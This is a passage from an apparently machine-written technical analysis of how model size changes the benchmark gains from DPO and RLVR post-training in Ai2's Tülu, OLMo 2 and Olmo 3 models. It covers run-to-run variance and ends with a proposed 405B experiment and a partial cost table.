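| PopQA | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

The table's 32B Instruct scores match those in Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct-SFT*, and Ai2's *Olmo-3-32B-Think-DPO* differs from the table only on OMEGA, by 0.2 points. But Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo 3 Think* lists the 7B OMEGA scores in the opposite order, which would turn a 4.5-point gain from RLVR into a 2.7-point loss. The table's order is more likely to be right, because the RLVR data included 15,000 OMEGA training problems and Ettinger and colleagues say this stage targeted the benchmark.

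The team also measured how much scores vary when the same model takes the same test again. The standard deviation was 0.25 points on MATH, 0.54 on AIME 2024, 0.88 on IFEval and 1.24 on AlpacaEval. The 7B scores are means of three runs. If the 32B scores come from single runs, a size effect Δ, which combines two scores at each size, has a standard error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}+\tfrac{1}{3}+1+1} \approx 1.6\,\sigma$$

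This comes to 0.4 points on MATH and 2 on AlpacaEval. It does not include error from the choice of test questions or from variation between training runs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

The average gains at the two sizes were:

| Average gain | 7B | 32B | Size effect Δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think, DPO | +2.2 | +2.0 | −0.2 |
| Think, RLVR (November model) | +2.8 | +1.7 | −1.1 |
| Instruct, DPO | +7.4 | +10.3 | +2.9 |
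| Instruct, RLVR | +4.2 | +5.6 | +1.4 |

The Think models gained less than the Instruct models at both sizes, partly because they already scored much higher after SFT. On MATH, both Think models were already less than 6 points from a perfect score. As with the largest Tülu 3 model, DPO lowered the 7B Think model's MATH score and RLVR then more than made up the loss. Here the smaller model gained more from RLVR, 2.7 points compared with 0.2, but most of that gain recovered what DPO had lost. Over both stages, the two sizes gained almost the same amount, 0.7 and 0.5 points.

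### What the new pairs did for a 32B student

DPO raised the 7B and 32B Think models' averages on the 17 benchmarks by nearly the same amount, although after SFT the 7B was 12.6 points behind Qwen 3 32B and the 32B was only 5.1 points behind. If the models learned mainly from the quality of the preferred answers, the 32B should have gained less than the 7B. The similar gains fit the idea that the difference within each pair matters more, since both models trained on pairs with the same large difference.

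Some individual scores more directly support the idea that a 32B student can learn from preferred answers by a model no better than itself. On PopQA, the 32B Think model scored 2.4 points higher than Qwen 3 32B before DPO, which added another 3.9 points, the same gain as at 7B. On AlpacaEval 2, it started 6.5 points behind Qwen 3 32B and finished 3 points ahead. On ZebraLogic, the 32B Instruct model rose from 30.6 to 51.1, while Qwen 3 32B scores 28.4 without its reasoning mode.

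Another possible explanation for the ZebraLogic result is that DPO restored some of the models' reasoning ability from earlier training, rather than teaching them anything new. After SFT, both Instruct models scored 39.9 points lower than the Think model of the same size. DPO added 10.4 points at 7B and 20.5 at 32B. If so, the larger model recovered about twice as much of the lost ability.

ZebraLogic, OMEGA and LiveCodeBench together account for about 70% of the larger average DPO gain in the 32B Instruct model. The sizes differ most on LiveCodeBench, where scores rose 14.2 points at 32B and fell 1.2 at 7B. AlpacaEval 2 also contributes when the gain is measured in points, but in log-odds DPO added 1.01 at 7B and 1.15 at 32B. That difference is about 1.5 standard errors, counting only the variation between repeated tests, so it could be chance. The 32B model's larger gain is therefore mainly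 in reasoning and programming rather than in how much a judge liked its answers.

The two comparisons of preference data both used 7B models, so it is still unclear whether Qwen 3 0.6B is the best source of rejected answers for a 32B student. A model that small makes many mistakes that a 32B model would rarely make, so a somewhat stronger one might provide more useful contrasts.

### Controlling answer length

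In a fifth of the pairs in Ai2's unfiltered Instruct data, the preferred answer was more than about 540 tokens longer than the rejected one, partly because larger models write more. Training on such pairs tends to lengthen a model's answers, as DPO did in Tülu 2. To limit this, the team dropped chat and multi-turn pairs whose answers differed by more than 100 tokens. It tried several cutoffs and picked the final checkpoint by weighing scores against length and by reading sample answers.

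The filter made the model's answers substantially shorter but lowered its scores after DPO, especially on MATH and AIME, where longer working helps. Ai2's testers still almost always preferred the shorter answers. After RLVR, the 7B model trained on filtered pairs overtook the one trained on unfiltered pairs, and its training was more stable. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that this was because answers were limited to 8,000 tokens during RLVR, so a model that reasoned concisely could fit more useful work into each attempt. The 32B Instruct model had a limit of 16,000 tokens, so conciseness may have helped it less.

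The Think data had no such filter because longer reasoning was useful there. SFT and DPO had already taught the 7B Think model to write very long responses, which became slightly shorter at first during RLVR and then slowly lengthened. They averaged 14,628 tokens in one measurement, more than 40 times the length of answers in the OLMo 2 7B run.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always make responses longer. In its RL-Zero experiments, Ai2 also applied it directly to pretrained Olmo 3 models, without SFT or DPO. Responses from an early base model trained on too little reasoning data during mid-training stayed about the same length, while those from another early version grew longer. The two models were trained on different data, so a change in response length during RLVR at one size can reflect the base model's training.

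### RLVR in the Instruct models

The Instruct line offers better support than OLMo 2 for Ai2's earlier statement that RLVR helps math more in larger models, although the MATH score in points shows the opposite:

| MATH gain, Instruct | DPO, 7B | DPO, 32B | RLVR, 7B | RLVR, 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points | 14.5 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 6.8 |
| Share of errors removed | 42% | 48% | 38% | 51% |
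| Change in log-odds | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.78 |

The 32B model started RLVR at 86.6%, so it could gain at most 13.4 points. RLVR halved its errors, and its advantage in log-odds over the 7B model is more than two standard errors. The gains differed much more on AIME 2025, where neither model was near 100%. The two models started within 3 points of each other, and RLVR added 12.1 points at 7B and 34.6 at 32B. AIME has only 30 problems a year, but the 32B model also gained more on the 2024 problems, with 32.6 points compared with 20.8 at 7B.

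The longer answer limit at 32B probably doesn't explain the AIME results, because Ai2 tried both limits at both sizes and found that they made little difference to the scores. It chose different limits because of undesirable behavior it noticed while trying out the models. The number of training steps could still matter, as could the choice of final checkpoint, which depended partly on length and on testers' impressions.

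The 32B model's larger average gain from RLVR depended on the two AIME tests. Without them, the average gain was 2.5 points at 7B and 1.8 at 32B. The 7B also gained more on all three programming benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, it gained 10.7 points and the 32B gained 5.1, though the 32B had improved much more during DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, RLVR lowered the 32B model's score by 9.9 points and the 7B's by 2.4.

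### The longer run behind Olmo 3.1

Ai2 stopped reinforcement learning on the first 32B Think model after 750 steps. After the November release, it continued the run to 2,300 steps, which took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, according to Ettinger and colleagues. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price the team uses in its own cost estimate, the extension would have cost about $226,000. The resulting model, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, is the same size as the November model, started from the same DPO checkpoint and used the same RLVR prompts. Apart from evaluation noise, differences between the two therefore come from the additional training.

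The table gives the total RLVR gain, measured from the DPO checkpoint:

| RLVR gain, Think | 7B | 32B, 750 steps | 32B, 2,300 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of 17 | +2.8 | +1.7 | +4.6 |
| AIME 2024 | −3.0 | +0.8 | +4.6 |
| AIME 2025 | +1.9 | +1.8 | +7.4 |
| OMEGA | +4.5 | +5.4 | +8.2 |
| ZebraLogic | +5.9 | +1.5 | +5.6 |
| IFEval | +12.3 | +8.4 | +13.2 |
| IFBench | +13.3 | +13.2 | +33.7 |
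| AlpacaEval 2 | +1.5 | −4.4 | −9.5 |
| Safety | +3.0 | +3.5 | +18.3 |

The longer run reverses the size effect. On average, RLVR improved the 7B by 1.1 points more than the November 32B, but it improved the December 32B by 1.9 points more than the 7B. On AIME 2025, the 7B and the November 32B gained about the same amount, while the December 32B gained 5.5 points more than the 7B.

With the longer training run, the average gain is larger at 32B than at 7B only if IFBench and safety are included. Without those two benchmarks, the average gain is 2.1 points at 7B, 0.8 for the November 32B model and 1.8 for the December 32B model, so the extra training closes most of the gap. Even then, changing only the length of the run moved the 32B gain by 1 point, as large as many of the size effects in the earlier families.

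A fair comparison would also extend the 7B Think run, but Ai2 did not release a 7B model trained that way. The original 7B run made about one pass through its prompts. It may have had more steps than the first 32B run, since the 7B model card uses "step_1375" as an example of a checkpoint name, but the same example appears on another model's card. At 32B, the average score was still rising when Ai2 ran out of computing time. Progress had slowed only slightly, from about 2.3 points per thousand steps in the first part of the run to 1.9 in the second.

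Longer training also lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score to 69.1, the same as after SFT, which erased the gain from DPO. In an experiment at 7B, training only on prompts with checkable conditions had raised IFEval scores and lowered AlpacaEval scores, while training on a mix of domains kept both high. The 32B run also used a mix, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 78.6 to 74.2 and then 69.1 as its IFEval score rose from 80.6 to 89.0 and then 93.8. A mix may therefore protect AlpacaEval scores less in longer runs, in larger models, or in both.

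The safety score rose by 14.8 points between the November and December models. Ettinger and colleagues do not discuss this increase and describe most benchmarks outside math, reasoning and instruction-following as largely unchanged. One possible cause is the 7,129 chat prompts that Ai2 took from Tülu 3's SFT data, which includes safety examples. If some of the reference answers were refusals, the judge that compared the model's responses with them would have rewarded refusing. In OLMo 2, by contrast, RLVR lowered the 32B model's safety score by 6 points.

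The Think models had more room to improve on safety than the Instruct models, which scored about 24 to 27 points higher after SFT. DeepSeek-R1 generated the Think models' SFT answers to safety prompts, so the Think models may have learned R1's readiness to comply. A 32B model trained on R1's answers scores 63.6 on the same test, close to the 32B Think model's 64.8 after SFT. DPO and RLVR together lowered the Instruct models' safety scores by similar amounts, 1.9 points at 7B and 2.6 at 32B. The drop came during RLVR at 7B and during DPO at 32B.

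### Other differences between 7B and 32B

| | 7B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main pretraining, in tokens | up to 5.9 trillion | 5.5 trillion |
| Long-context training, in tokens | 50 billion | 100 billion |
| Think SFT examples | 2,268,468 | 2,253,916 |
| Difficulty filter for Think RLVR prompts | based on the 7B DPO checkpoint | none of its own; reused the 7B's prompts |
| Think RLVR | about one pass | 750 steps, later 2,300 |
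| Answer limit in Instruct RLVR, in tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| Think release | November 20, 2025 | November 20 and December 12, 2025 |
| Instruct release | November 20, 2025 | December 12, 2025 |

The small difference in SFT examples comes from extra filtering before the 32B run, which removed irrelevant prompts, as well as answers in which the model claimed to be another company's. The difficulty filter for RLVR prompts probably mattered more. For the 7B Think model, the team used the DPO checkpoint to generate eight answers to each prompt and dropped the prompts it got right more than 62.5% of the time. The team then reused the remaining prompts for the 32B model to save time and computation, although a stronger model would find more of them easy.

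Active sampling reduced the harm. It discards prompts whose answers all earn the same reward, because they give GRPO no training signal, and generates answers to other prompts until the batch is full. The 32B model therefore still trained on full batches of useful examples, but those examples came from a set chosen for a weaker model.

For the Instruct line, Ai2 lists one dataset per stage for both sizes and says that the 32B model uses the 7B recipe. The Instruct comparison is therefore the cleaner of the two, even though the models came out three weeks apart. The two sizes may still have trained on different numbers of preference pairs, because Ettinger and colleagues tuned that number. They found that AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME scores kept rising.

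The gain from RLVR also depends on whether DPO came first. In a 7B Think experiment with 1,000 steps of RLVR, the average over ten benchmarks rose 1.8 points (from 70.1 to 71.9) when RLVR followed SFT directly, and 1.4 points (from 72.7 to 74.1) when it followed DPO. The difference in gains is small and comes from single evaluations, but the two stages seem to produce some of the same improvements. RLVR may therefore add less at model sizes where DPO works well.

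### Later releases

As of early December 2026, Olmo 3 and 3.1 appear to be Ai2's newest models with scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR at more than one size. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* (December 1, 2026) describes a newer research agent, but it comes only as a 4B model.

A day earlier, Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presented five new pretrained models, from 275M to 2.7B parameters. Ai2 trained all of them with the same recipe and released 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. It trained the larger models on more data, from 423 billion tokens in the main phase at 275M to 5.07 trillion at 2.7B. A trend line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the benchmark average of the largest to within 0.3 points. At least over this range, pretraining performance was therefore far more predictable than the effects of DPO and RLVR have been.

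Park's *Olmicro* (2026), a summary on a Korean PyTorch forum, notes that Ai2 reported SFT and reinforcement learning experiments but released only the pretrained models. In one experiment, reinforcement learning applied directly to the 2.7B model raised its score on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, from 37.4% to 77.3%, according to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026). This 39.9-point gain is several times larger than any MATH gain from RLVR in the Tülu and OLMo families, although the model is smaller than nearly all of theirs. The gain is probably larger because no SFT or DPO stage had already taught this model to solve such problems. Applying the same reinforcement learning to all five Olmicro models would test for a size effect with little compute, though their different amounts of pretraining data could also affect the results.

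## Separating the effect of size from the effect of the recipe

In all four families, models of different sizes also differ in their data, settings or starting points, so a difference between two models' gains from a training stage cannot be attributed to size alone. The effect of size is how much the gain would change if only the number of parameters changed. This effect depends on whether both models train with the same settings or each trains with the settings that suit it best.

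### Same settings or best settings

Let *g*(*N*, *r*) be the stage gain at size *N* with recipe *r*, which includes the data, the learning rate and everything else that developers choose. The first version of the question holds the recipe constant:

$$\Delta_{\text{same}}(r) = g(N_{\text{large}}, r) - g(N_{\text{small}}, r)$$

The second gives each size the recipe that works best for it:

$$\Delta_{\text{best}} = \max_r g(N_{\text{large}}, r) - \max_r g(N_{\text{small}}, r)$$

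The two can have different answers, as an invented example with two learning rates shows:

| Points gained | Low rate | High rate | Better rate for each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small model | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Large model | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Size effect | +4 | −4 | +1 |

A developer who wants to reuse a small model's recipe unchanged needs the first kind of answer for that recipe, while someone deciding whether a stage is still worthwhile for a large model needs the second.

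Tülu 2 comes closest to comparing model sizes under the same settings, because Ai2 used identical DPO settings and preference pairs at all three sizes. Olmo 3 is closer to comparing each size under its own best settings. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times to search for good settings, and chose 150,000 preference pairs for the 7B Think model and 200,000 for the 32B. For Tülu 3, Ai2 tuned the 8B model thoroughly, the 70B less and the 405B hardly at all, so its results fit neither kind of comparison.

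Comparing model sizes under identical settings can still be unfair. In reinforcement learning, for example, developers choose how many answers the model writes to each prompt. According to *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), the best number for a given amount of computation depends on the model's capacity, the size of the data set and the difficulty of the problems. Using the same number for all sizes would therefore suit some models better than others. It can also be unclear what counts as identical. If developers use an 8B value model to train both an 8B and a 405B language model, it is as large as the first but only about a fiftieth the size of the second.

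Larger models also tend to start a stage with higher scores, which affects how much they can gain. Lambert and colleagues saw this effect of starting score at a fixed model size when they ran RLVR on GSM8K problems from an SFT checkpoint and from a DPO checkpoint trained from it. Both runs reached the same level of reward, so the weaker SFT checkpoint gained more during training, although starting from the stronger DPO checkpoint usually led to better test scores.

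If a large model gains little on GSM8K because it already solves 94% of the problems, its size is indirectly responsible for the small gain, which could be counted as part of the size effect. But finding out whether large models learn better from rewards requires comparing models that start at similar levels. Varying the starting level at one size is also informative. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the same reinforcement learning to 37 checkpoints from the pretraining and mid-training of OLMo 2 7B. Its rewards are random, so it doesn't measure RLVR gains, but training the same checkpoints with real rewards would show how much the gain depends on starting ability alone.

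### How much repeated runs differ

Two training runs with the same recipe give different results if their random seeds differ. The seed determines the random choices in a run, such as the order of the training examples. Lambert and colleagues repeated SFT with five seeds at 8B and three at 70B:

| Size | Average score of each run | Range | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 59.8, 59.8, 59.8, 59.9, 60.1 | 0.3 | 0.13 |
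| 70B | 70.0, 71.8, 72.6 | 2.6 | 1.33 |

The 2.6-point range between SFT seeds at 70B is nearly as large as the 3.3 points that DPO added to that model's average, and far larger than the 0.1 points that RLVR added. At 8B, the DPO gain of 4.0 points is more than ten times the range between seeds, while the RLVR gain of 0.4 points is barely larger than that range. These comparisons are rough, because SFT seeds don't show how much DPO or RLVR runs vary, and Ai2 usually released only one run per size for those stages.

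Ai2 kept the best SFT run at each size, which could make the gain from DPO appear to depend on size. The best run was 1.1 points above the mean at 70B and 0.2 above it at 8B. If DPO would have brought all the runs of a given size to about the same final score, starting from the best one reduced the measured DPO gain by 1.1 points at 70B and 0.2 at 8B. That 0.9-point difference would more than explain why the measured gain was 0.7 points smaller at 70B. If the best run's advantage lasted through DPO, the choice of run had no effect on the gain. Running DPO from the other SFT seeds would show which is the case.

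Other groups have repeated only the reinforcement learning stage. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35B model on machine learning tasks with three seeds from one SFT checkpoint. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 7B and 32B models on programming problems with three seeds each. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) ran math training three times at each of many sizes, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 models.

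| Source | Model | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *MLToolBench* | 35B | 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7B | 0.7 to 1.0 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32B | up to 0.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, 7B | 1.5 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, 32B | 0.6 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, 72B | 1.4 |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3 Instruct, 8B | 2.6 |
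| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3 Instruct, 70B | 4.2 |

The spread doesn't consistently rise or fall with size, so the noisier SFT results at 70B may not be typical of large models. The Llama figures are also the largest, and they are the most relevant to Tülu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1 base models. Part of the spread comes from the test itself, because it has only 500 problems and the models' answers are sampled at random.

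RLVR raised the MATH score by 6.7 points more at 405B than at 70B, with a standard error of about 1.4 from the choice of test questions. If repeated runs vary by 1 point at each size, the total standard error is 2.0, less than a third of the difference. If they vary by 4.2 points, it is about 6, and the difference could easily be luck. I expect the variation in the Tülu 3 runs to be closer to 1 point, because the 70B model barely moved from its DPO checkpoint and the 405B run lasted only 75 steps, but nobody has measured it. Subtracting the points that the 405B model merely recovered reduces the difference to 3.2, which is only 1.6 standard errors even if runs vary by just 1 point.

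The MATH score at 405B had already risen by more than 5 points after 25 steps, as Lambert and colleagues report, and it kept rising. That makes it unlikely that the final checkpoint was just a lucky one. It doesn't show that a second run would have climbed as fast, since variation between checkpoints of one run is a different quantity from variation between runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns against confusing the two. It also estimates how many seeds it takes to confirm a gain when runs vary by 5 points: 16 for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and about 99 for a 2-point gain. These numbers fit the usual formula for comparing two groups:

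$$n \approx 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here *n* is the number of runs in each group, σ the standard deviation between runs and δ the true difference. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula also works for a size effect if every run at a given size starts from the same checkpoint. If σ is 1 point, confirming a size effect takes two runs per size for a 3-point effect, four for a 2-point effect and sixteen for a 1-point effect. Many of the size effects in Ai2's families are between 1 and 3 points, and each was measured with one run per size.

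Testing on more questions would not solve this. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between training runs was about twice the sampling error researchers usually report.

### Choices made at 8B and on the reported benchmarks

Ai2 ran most of its experiments with Tülu 3's preference mix on 8B models. Lambert and colleagues list fourteen average scores from these experiments, between 60.54 and 62.27. The best mix beat the next one by 0.28 points, about the same as the range across SFT seeds at that size, so the ranking near the top may be partly luck. Even if correct, the ranking is for 8B models. A recipe developed at 8B and adapted for larger models gives the 8B model an advantage, which could make DPO appear to help less as models get larger.

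The choice of settings can matter more than any of the size effects. An early Tülu 3 checkpoint had an average score of 55.7. After length-normalized DPO on the same training data, the average ranged from 46.8 (a loss of 8.9 points) to 57.3 (a gain of 1.6), depending on β, the learning rate and the number of epochs.

For RLVR, Ai2 again made more attempts with the 8B model. Some 8B runs reached 89.4% on GSM8K and 84.8% on IFEval, compared with 87.6% and 82.4% for the released model, but they tended to do worse on other benchmarks. If Ai2 had selected only for GSM8K, it could have reported a gain of 5.1 points instead of 3.3. It chose a model that balanced the benchmarks, and a different balance would have changed the apparent effects of size.

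Choosing the best checkpoint within a run also inflates gains. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their measured scores vary randomly, the highest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of half a point, that adds about 0.8 points, slightly more than the MATH gain at 70B. The bias at 70B was probably smaller, because Ai2 didn't choose checkpoints by their MATH scores alone. At 405B there was little or no bias, because Ai2 released the last checkpoint it had saved.

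One way to check for these problems is to use benchmarks that played no part in development. Lambert and colleagues paired five of their development benchmarks with five unseen ones that test similar skills, and scored the 8B and 70B models on both sets:

| Average DPO gain | 8B | 70B | Size effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five development benchmarks | +3.4 | +2.4 | −1.0 |
| Five unseen benchmarks | +2.0 | +3.3 | +1.3 |
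| Unseen benchmarks without BigCodeBench | +3.0 | +1.5 | −1.5 |

DPO helped the 8B model more on the development benchmarks but the 70B model more on the unseen ones. This difference comes from one test, BigCodeBench, which has 148 programming problems. After DPO, the 70B model solved about 16 more of them and the 8B model solved about 3 fewer. When BigCodeBench is left out of the average, the 8B model gained more on the unseen benchmarks too.

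The math results give more reason to doubt that gains on MATH generalize. DPO added 10.5 points on MATH at 8B and 8.6 at 70B, but on the unseen DeepMind Math it added only 0.7 at 8B and subtracted 0.3 at 70B. Lambert and colleagues concluded that their development process had somewhat overfitted to MATH. They mainly blame the models' learned habit of writing their work in LaTeX, a typesetting language, even where the exercise didn't call for it, which disrupted both the reasoning and the extraction of answers. RLVR's gains carried over better at 8B, where it added 1.7 points on MATH and 2.4 on DeepMind Math. Ai2 published no unseen scores for the 405B model, so its 7.4-point gain on MATH may not reflect an equal gain in mathematical ability.

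### What full documentation adds

With Ai2's releases, researchers can tell which training stage produced a gain, list how runs differ, and repeat any run with one change. Ai2's second RLVR run from the same 8B DPO checkpoint, which produced Tülu 3.1 8B, showed how useful such repeats can be.

Tülu 3 trained the 405B model on MATH alone and the two smaller models on the mixed prompts. Because size and data changed together, neither documentation nor statistical adjustment can separate their effects without results from combinations that nobody has run. The same problem applies to size and algorithm in OLMo 2.

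The releases also don't cover every run that Ai2 made. Lambert and colleagues mention initial RLVR runs at 405B in which prompts with checkable conditions "did not help much", but they give no scores. Scores from those runs would be the only direct evidence of how the choice of prompts affected the largest model.

### Studies that vary size under one RLVR recipe

The most thorough study of this kind is by Tan and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5 models at seven sizes from 0.5B to 72B. All of them used GRPO on the same set of more than 50,000 math problems, with the same learning rate, batch size and KL penalty. The researchers did this for both base and chat models, and measured progress on 500 problems that they had held out. They also fitted a curve to estimate the most that each base model could gain:

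| | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated achievable gain, in points | 7.3 | 18.8 | 25.2 | 32.8 | 30.8 |

The gain grew substantially from 3B to 32B, by far more than the variation between runs, and then leveled off. These estimates come from the first 30% of each run, so the small drop from 32B to 72B means little.

Their main formula describes how the error rate *L* falls as the amount of training data *D* grows:

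$$L \propto D^{-k(N)}, \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}$$

The exponent *k* measures how efficiently a model of size *N* learns. It rises with size toward a limit, *K*_max, and reaches half of that limit at size *N*₀. The team repeated the experiment on four of Meta's Llama 3 chat models, from 1B to 70B, and one of the fits gave a *K*_max of 0.091 and an *N*₀ of 12.7 billion. With these values, each doubling of the training data would remove 2.4% of the remaining errors at 8B and 5.2% at 70B. The formula gives 5.9% at 405B, though that is well beyond the sizes tested.

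By this formula, most of the benefit of size comes between 8B and 70B, and little is left between 70B and 405B. Tülu 3 shows the opposite pattern, with RLVR removing 3% of MATH errors at 8B, 2% at 70B and 18% at 405B. The study therefore supports Ai2's general idea that larger models gain more from verifiable rewards, but not the idea that size explains the jump at 405B. By the formula, the 70B result looks like the anomaly. The comparison is imperfect because Meta's chat models had different post-training from Tülu's, and the study used GRPO rather than PPO.

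Even this study shows only how the models compare under the same settings, because the team did not search for the best learning rate at each size. With equal amounts of data, the larger model always did better, but with equal computation, the 32B model was ahead of the 72B at first because it could complete more training steps. The benefit was mostly limited to math. Scores in programming and science hardly changed, and performance on logic puzzles got worse in the larger models, especially the 14B.

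Comparing models with equal starting scores avoids the ceiling problem, and *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) includes a close match. It tested Qwen2.5 base models on six benchmarks before and after training with SimpleRL, a public reinforcement learning recipe. The 7B model rose from 37.9% to 51.0% and the 14B from 37.7% to 54.6%, a gain 3.8 points larger at 14B. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts barely changed at either size (75.4% to 76.0% at 7B, and 77.4% both times at 14B). The larger gain at 14B therefore came from solving problems more reliably rather than solving a wider range of them. Only one model was trained at each size, so the 3.8-point difference is at most suggestive.

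Two other studies compare training methods across sizes. *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) tested models from 3B to 32B on questions about cause and effect after either RLVR or SFT. RLVR did significantly better than SFT on some kinds of question, but only from 7B up. *Composition-RL* (2026) combined existing problems into harder ones. The extra math gain over ordinary RLVR rose with size, from 3.6% at 4B to 14.3% at 30B. This fits Ai2's suggestion that larger models benefit more from difficult, specialized data. However, the 30B model activates only some of its parameters for each token, and it ended up behind the 14B model. If larger models gain more from hard problems, the size effect depends on the data, and the 405B model's MATH-only training would favor it.

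The length of training affects the comparison as well. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe the progress of a run by

$$R_C - R_0 = (A - R_0) \times \frac{1}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here *R*_0 is the score at the start, *R_C* is the score after an amount of computation *C*, and *A* is the ceiling that the run approaches. *C*_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. Suppose two models of different sizes will both eventually gain 30 points, with a *B* of 1, but one has a *C*_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours and the other 4,000. They will have gained 15 and 6 points after 1,000 GPU-hours, and 28 and 24 points after 16,000. A short run can therefore show a large effect of size even when the final gains are equal.

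Khatri and colleagues used the same recipe to train an 8B model and Llama 4 Scout, a larger model that activates 17 billion parameters at a time. Scout approached a higher performance ceiling, but it may not have gained more from training, because it may also have started higher. The two models also differ in design, so the difference in their ceilings can't be attributed to size alone. In the same study, fixing the numerical precision of one layer raised the 8B model's ceiling from 52% to 61%, so a technical detail can matter as much as a large change in the number of parameters.

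Together, these studies make it likely that RLVR improves math performance more in larger models, at least up to about 32B parameters. None of them tested a model near 405B.

### Studies that vary size or data under DPO

The best evidence on DPO concerns its hyperparameters. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models at five sizes from 0.6B to 14B, using Ai2's SFT and preference data for the Olmo 3 Instruct models. They trained every size with the same nine combinations of three learning rates and three values of β, and tested additional settings at some sizes.

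At 4B, the best settings beat the worst by 295 Elo points (1.70 in log-odds of winning), while DPO improved on the SFT checkpoint by 176 points (1.01). This DPO gain is similar to the Tülu 3 models' gains on AlpacaEval 2. The gap between settings is larger, so bad settings could have wiped out those gains. The worst settings left the 4B model below its SFT checkpoint.

The nine combinations ranked similarly on chat benchmarks at 0.6B and 1.7B (rank correlation 0.70) and fairly similarly among the three larger models (0.48 to 0.82). Between the two groups, every correlation was negative (−0.72 to −0.13), so settings that worked well for the small models tended to work badly for the larger ones. On all eleven benchmarks combined, the best combination at 1.7B was the worst of the nine at 4B. Comparing those two sizes at the same settings could therefore favor either one, depending on the settings,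 much as in the invented example above.

The best learning rate generally fell as model size increased, although it rose between 0.6B and 1.7B. This matches Ai2's practice in Tülu 3 but not in OLMo 2, where the 32B model had the highest of the published rates. The best settings also depended on the data. When the team replaced Ai2's pairs with UltraFeedback, the combination of settings that had been best at 8B and 14B became the worst. Ai2 had seen a similar reversal between two preference mixes at 70B. At 4B, the best learning rate also depended on the benchmark, with 4 × 10⁻⁷ best for the chat benchmarks and 2 × 10⁻⁶ best for the others.

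Mahadik and colleagues used one seed per combination, so some of the differences in ranking are noise. They also focus on which settings to choose, not on whether DPO adds more at larger sizes. But they released the scores for every run, including intermediate checkpoints, and a reader could combine these with the SFT models' scores to calculate both kinds of size effect across five sizes.

Two studies have reused Ai2's checkpoints. *When Data is the Algorithm* ran DPO with several preference datasets on the SFT checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and 7B, among other models. Unlike Ai2's releases, it tested each dataset at both sizes. Each model's settings stayed the same across datasets but differed between the two sizes. In one experiment, *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* ran DPO on the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint with answer pairs from different combinations of Qwen 2.5 models. The benefit of DPO grew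 with the quality gap between the preferred and rejected answers, up to a point, and then leveled off. Repeating that experiment at 70B would show whether larger models need a different gap.

There is no controlled evidence yet on whether DPO helps larger models more or less. DPO's gains rose with model size in OLMo 2 and, measured in log-odds, fell with size in Tülu 3, but both trends could reflect how well the settings suited each model.

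### An experiment for the 405B claim

For RLVR, Ai2's released checkpoints make a direct test possible. The claim to test is that RLVR raises MATH scores more at 405B than at 8B or 70B because of the model's size. The main alternatives are that the 405B model had better training data, that it was recovering points lost in DPO, and that one of the runs was unusually lucky or unlucky. A minimal experiment has to vary each of these separately:

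- three sizes: 8B, 70B and 405B
- two training sets: MATH alone, and the mixed prompts that Ai2 used for the smaller models
- two starting points: the SFT checkpoint and the DPO checkpoint
- two seeds for each combination

This makes 24 runs, eight at each size. All would use the learning rate, batch size and KL penalty of the original 405B run and stop after the same 75 steps. The researchers would score only the final checkpoint of each run, so that no one could pick a favorable one. They would also add DeepMind Math as an unseen test.

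Lambert and colleagues report that RLVR took 65 hours on 8 GPUs at 8B, 60 hours on 48 GPUs at 70B, and 46 hours on 256 GPUs at 405B. The cost at each size is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by $2, the price per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use.

| Size | GPU-hours per run | Runs | Total GPU-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 520 | 8 | 4,160 | $8,000 |
| 70B | 2,880 | 8 | 23,040 | $46,000 |
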